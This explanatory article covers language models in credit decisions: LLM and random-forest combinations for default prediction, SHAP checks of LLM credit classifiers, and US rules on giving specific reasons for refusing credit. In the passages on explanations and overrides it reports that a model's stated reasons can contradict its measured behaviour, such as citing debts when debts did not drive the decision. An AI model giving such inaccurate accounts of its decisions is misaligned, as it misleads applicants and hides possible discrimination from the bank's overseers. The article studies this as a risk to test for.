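Telling the language model to act as a trained random forest made no significant difference. Showing it fewer items helped. Choosing the 12 examples by difficulty or typicality led to worse predictions than choosing them at random.

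Datta and Prahallad recommend the combination in the fourth row. Adding the forest's prediction raised the language model's AUC from 0.72 to 0.78. The combination's recall was 0.118 higher than the forest's, and its F1 was 0.045 higher. They describe it as ranking like the forest while catching more defaulters.

The language model did not improve on the forest's ranking of customers. The combination's AUC was 0.008 lower than the forest's alone, a small but statistically significant difference. The combination did rank customers much better than the language model did alone.

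The remaining gains, in recall and F1, can come from moving the cutoff. The forest flagged only about 12% of customers, though 22% defaulted, so it could have flagged many more. The combination flagged about 19%, judging by its recall and F1.

In a separate experiment on all 6,000 test customers, Datta and Prahallad changed the forest's training so that defaulters counted for more, which works much like lowering the threshold for flagging someone. F1 rose from 0.458 to 0.538 without a language model. Repeating defaulters in the training data raised F1 almost as much, to 0.537, with a recall of 0.561.

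The next table converts the published rates into counts for 2,000 customers, 442 of whom default, and applies the earlier costs of 5 units for a missed defaulter and 1 for a good customer wrongly flagged.

| | Flagged | Defaulters caught | Good customers flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 247 | 165 | 82 | 1,467 |
| Language model with the forest's prediction | 386 | 217 | 169 | 1,294 |
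| Forest trained on repeated defaulters | 482 | 248 | 234 | 1,204 |

The language model saves a bank 173 units if only the top two rows are compared, but the bottom row saves more and costs almost nothing to run. The comparison with the bottom row is indirect, because its rates come from the full test set and the others from the 2,000 customers. But the ordinary forest had a lower F1 on the full set than on the smaller one, so the full set doesn't seem to have been easier. The study does not include a fair test, which would lower the forest's cutoff until it flagged 386 of the same 2,000 customers and then count the defaulters among them.

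The combination was less accurate overall than the forest, at about 80.3% compared with 82.1%. Which system is better depends on how much a missed defaulter costs, and neither the forest nor the language model received that information.

The study tested whether the language model's output added new information. The researchers gave a forest the language model's label and confidence as two extra inputs and compared it with a forest without them. Recall changed by 0.002, F1 by −0.004 and AUC by −0.002, and none of these changes was significant. The language model's confidence nevertheless ranked as the forest's most important input. An input can rank high merely because it summarizes the others well, so a high rank is not evidence that a layer adds information.

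Datta and Prahallad attribute this to both systems using the same items, from which the forest had already extracted the information. They note that a language model that could also read text might do better. Their results come from one model, one dataset and one draw of examples per prompt, and the forests in the final comparison were trained on only about 1,600 customers each.

### Explanations of credit risk and measured influence

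A loan officer who reads "her debts are high relative to her income" will assume that high debts lowered the model's estimate of the borrower's chance of repaying. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) checked such statements against measurements. It used about 396,000 loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and three small open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model received 21 facts about a loan and returned the probability that the borrower would repay it. The paper also compared the models with LightGBM, a decision-tree method similar to XGBoost.

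LightGBM had an AUC of 0.73, while the language models scored 0.67 (Gemma), 0.65 (Llama) and 0.61 (Qwen). Combining LightGBM with Gemma gave 0.70, lower than LightGBM alone. Gemma may still have had useful information, since a combination can do worse than its stronger model when it gives the weaker one too much weight. The researchers also removed job titles, loan titles and addresses to keep the comparison fair to LightGBM, so the language models couldn't use that text.

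They then measured the influence of each fact with SHAP, which reruns the model on many altered inputs. For a language model this took about 440 calls per loan, so they did it for only 250 loans. A bank could do that for an audit sample, but hardly for every loan.

Two of the 21 facts were close to a baseline score. LendingClub grades its loans from A to G and divides each grade into five sub-grades, from A1 for the safest to G5 for the riskiest. LightGBM relied most on the sub-grade, while all three language models relied most on the letter grade, which contains less information. SHAP can divide importance between two such closely related facts somewhat arbitrarily, but the same pattern in all three models suggests that they used the familiar label and made little use of the finer one. A bank that gives its language model both a score and a risk category might find that the model likewise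 relies more on the category.

The researchers also asked each model, separately from any loan, whether a given fact helped or hurt the chance of repayment. They report in detail how the answers compared with the measurements for two facts. On sub-grade, the answers agreed with the measurements. On the debt-to-income ratio, all three models answered that a higher ratio hurt. This matched the predictions of Llama and Qwen, but for Gemma, the most accurate of the three, a very high ratio raised the predicted chance of repayment.

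If Gemma declined a heavily indebted applicant and cited her debts as the reason, the explanation would sound normal but would be false. The evidence is limited, because a general answer about debt is not an explanation of a particular refusal, and AlMarri and colleagues tested only small models. But a bank can use their check on any model it can run repeatedly, by asking the model for the direction of an effect and then measuring it.

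A higher interest rate raised the predicted chance of repayment in LightGBM but lowered it in all three language models. A language model asked to explain LightGBM's prediction from general knowledge would probably get the direction of this effect wrong.

### The duty to give specific reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to a consumer to give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the act, sets the deadlines. For example, the lender must send notice within 30 days of taking adverse action, according to the OCC.

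Regulation B requires a lender to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. The lender can't just write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach the required score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. A reason that had no effect on the decision doesn't meet that standard, even if it would have been reasonable grounds for refusal, so a lender that gives such a rationalization can be in breach of the law.

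With a scorecard, the duty is easy to meet. The applicant with 190 points lost points mostly for her heavy use of credit, so the letter can give that as the reason. When a lender combines scoring with judgment, the commentary requires the reasons to come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. The letter has to name factors from the scorecard if she fails it, or what the reviewer relied on if she passes the scorecard and a reviewer then declines her.

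Every high-side override by a language model falls into the second group. Suppose the layer that detects closures but cites debts declines an applicant who scored 205, above the cutoff of 200. The bank can't give her score as the reason because she passed, so it can only give the model's stated reason, which is false.

A bank could avoid most of the problem by allowing the model only low-side overrides, which approve applicants the score declined, because approved applicants get no letter of refusal. In the lending example, this restriction would have given up all the savings, which came only from the model's 40 declines. Each of those declines would have required a letter with a true reason. The restriction also leaves a gray area when the score only recommends a decline and the model makes the final decision, because the applicant may then have failed the model's review as well as the scorecard.

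The letter is due within weeks, and it may take years to establish whether an override was a good decision. The bank therefore can't wait for outcomes, but it has time to rerun the file with the stated factor changed.

If the model only lists findings and ordinary code assigns points to each, the letter to the applicant can name the findings that lowered their score the most. The bank still has to verify the findings, because a letter that says their employer is closing is no better than a rationalization if that isn't true.

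The OCC's examiners also check whether a bank's management has made sure that exceptions don't discriminate on a prohibited basis, such as race or sex. If the language model declines one group more often and cites debts each time, its reason codes will look consistent. The bank can test for discrimination without relying on those reasons by comparing override rates between groups among applicants with similar scores and debts, and by rerunning files with names and neighborhoods changed.
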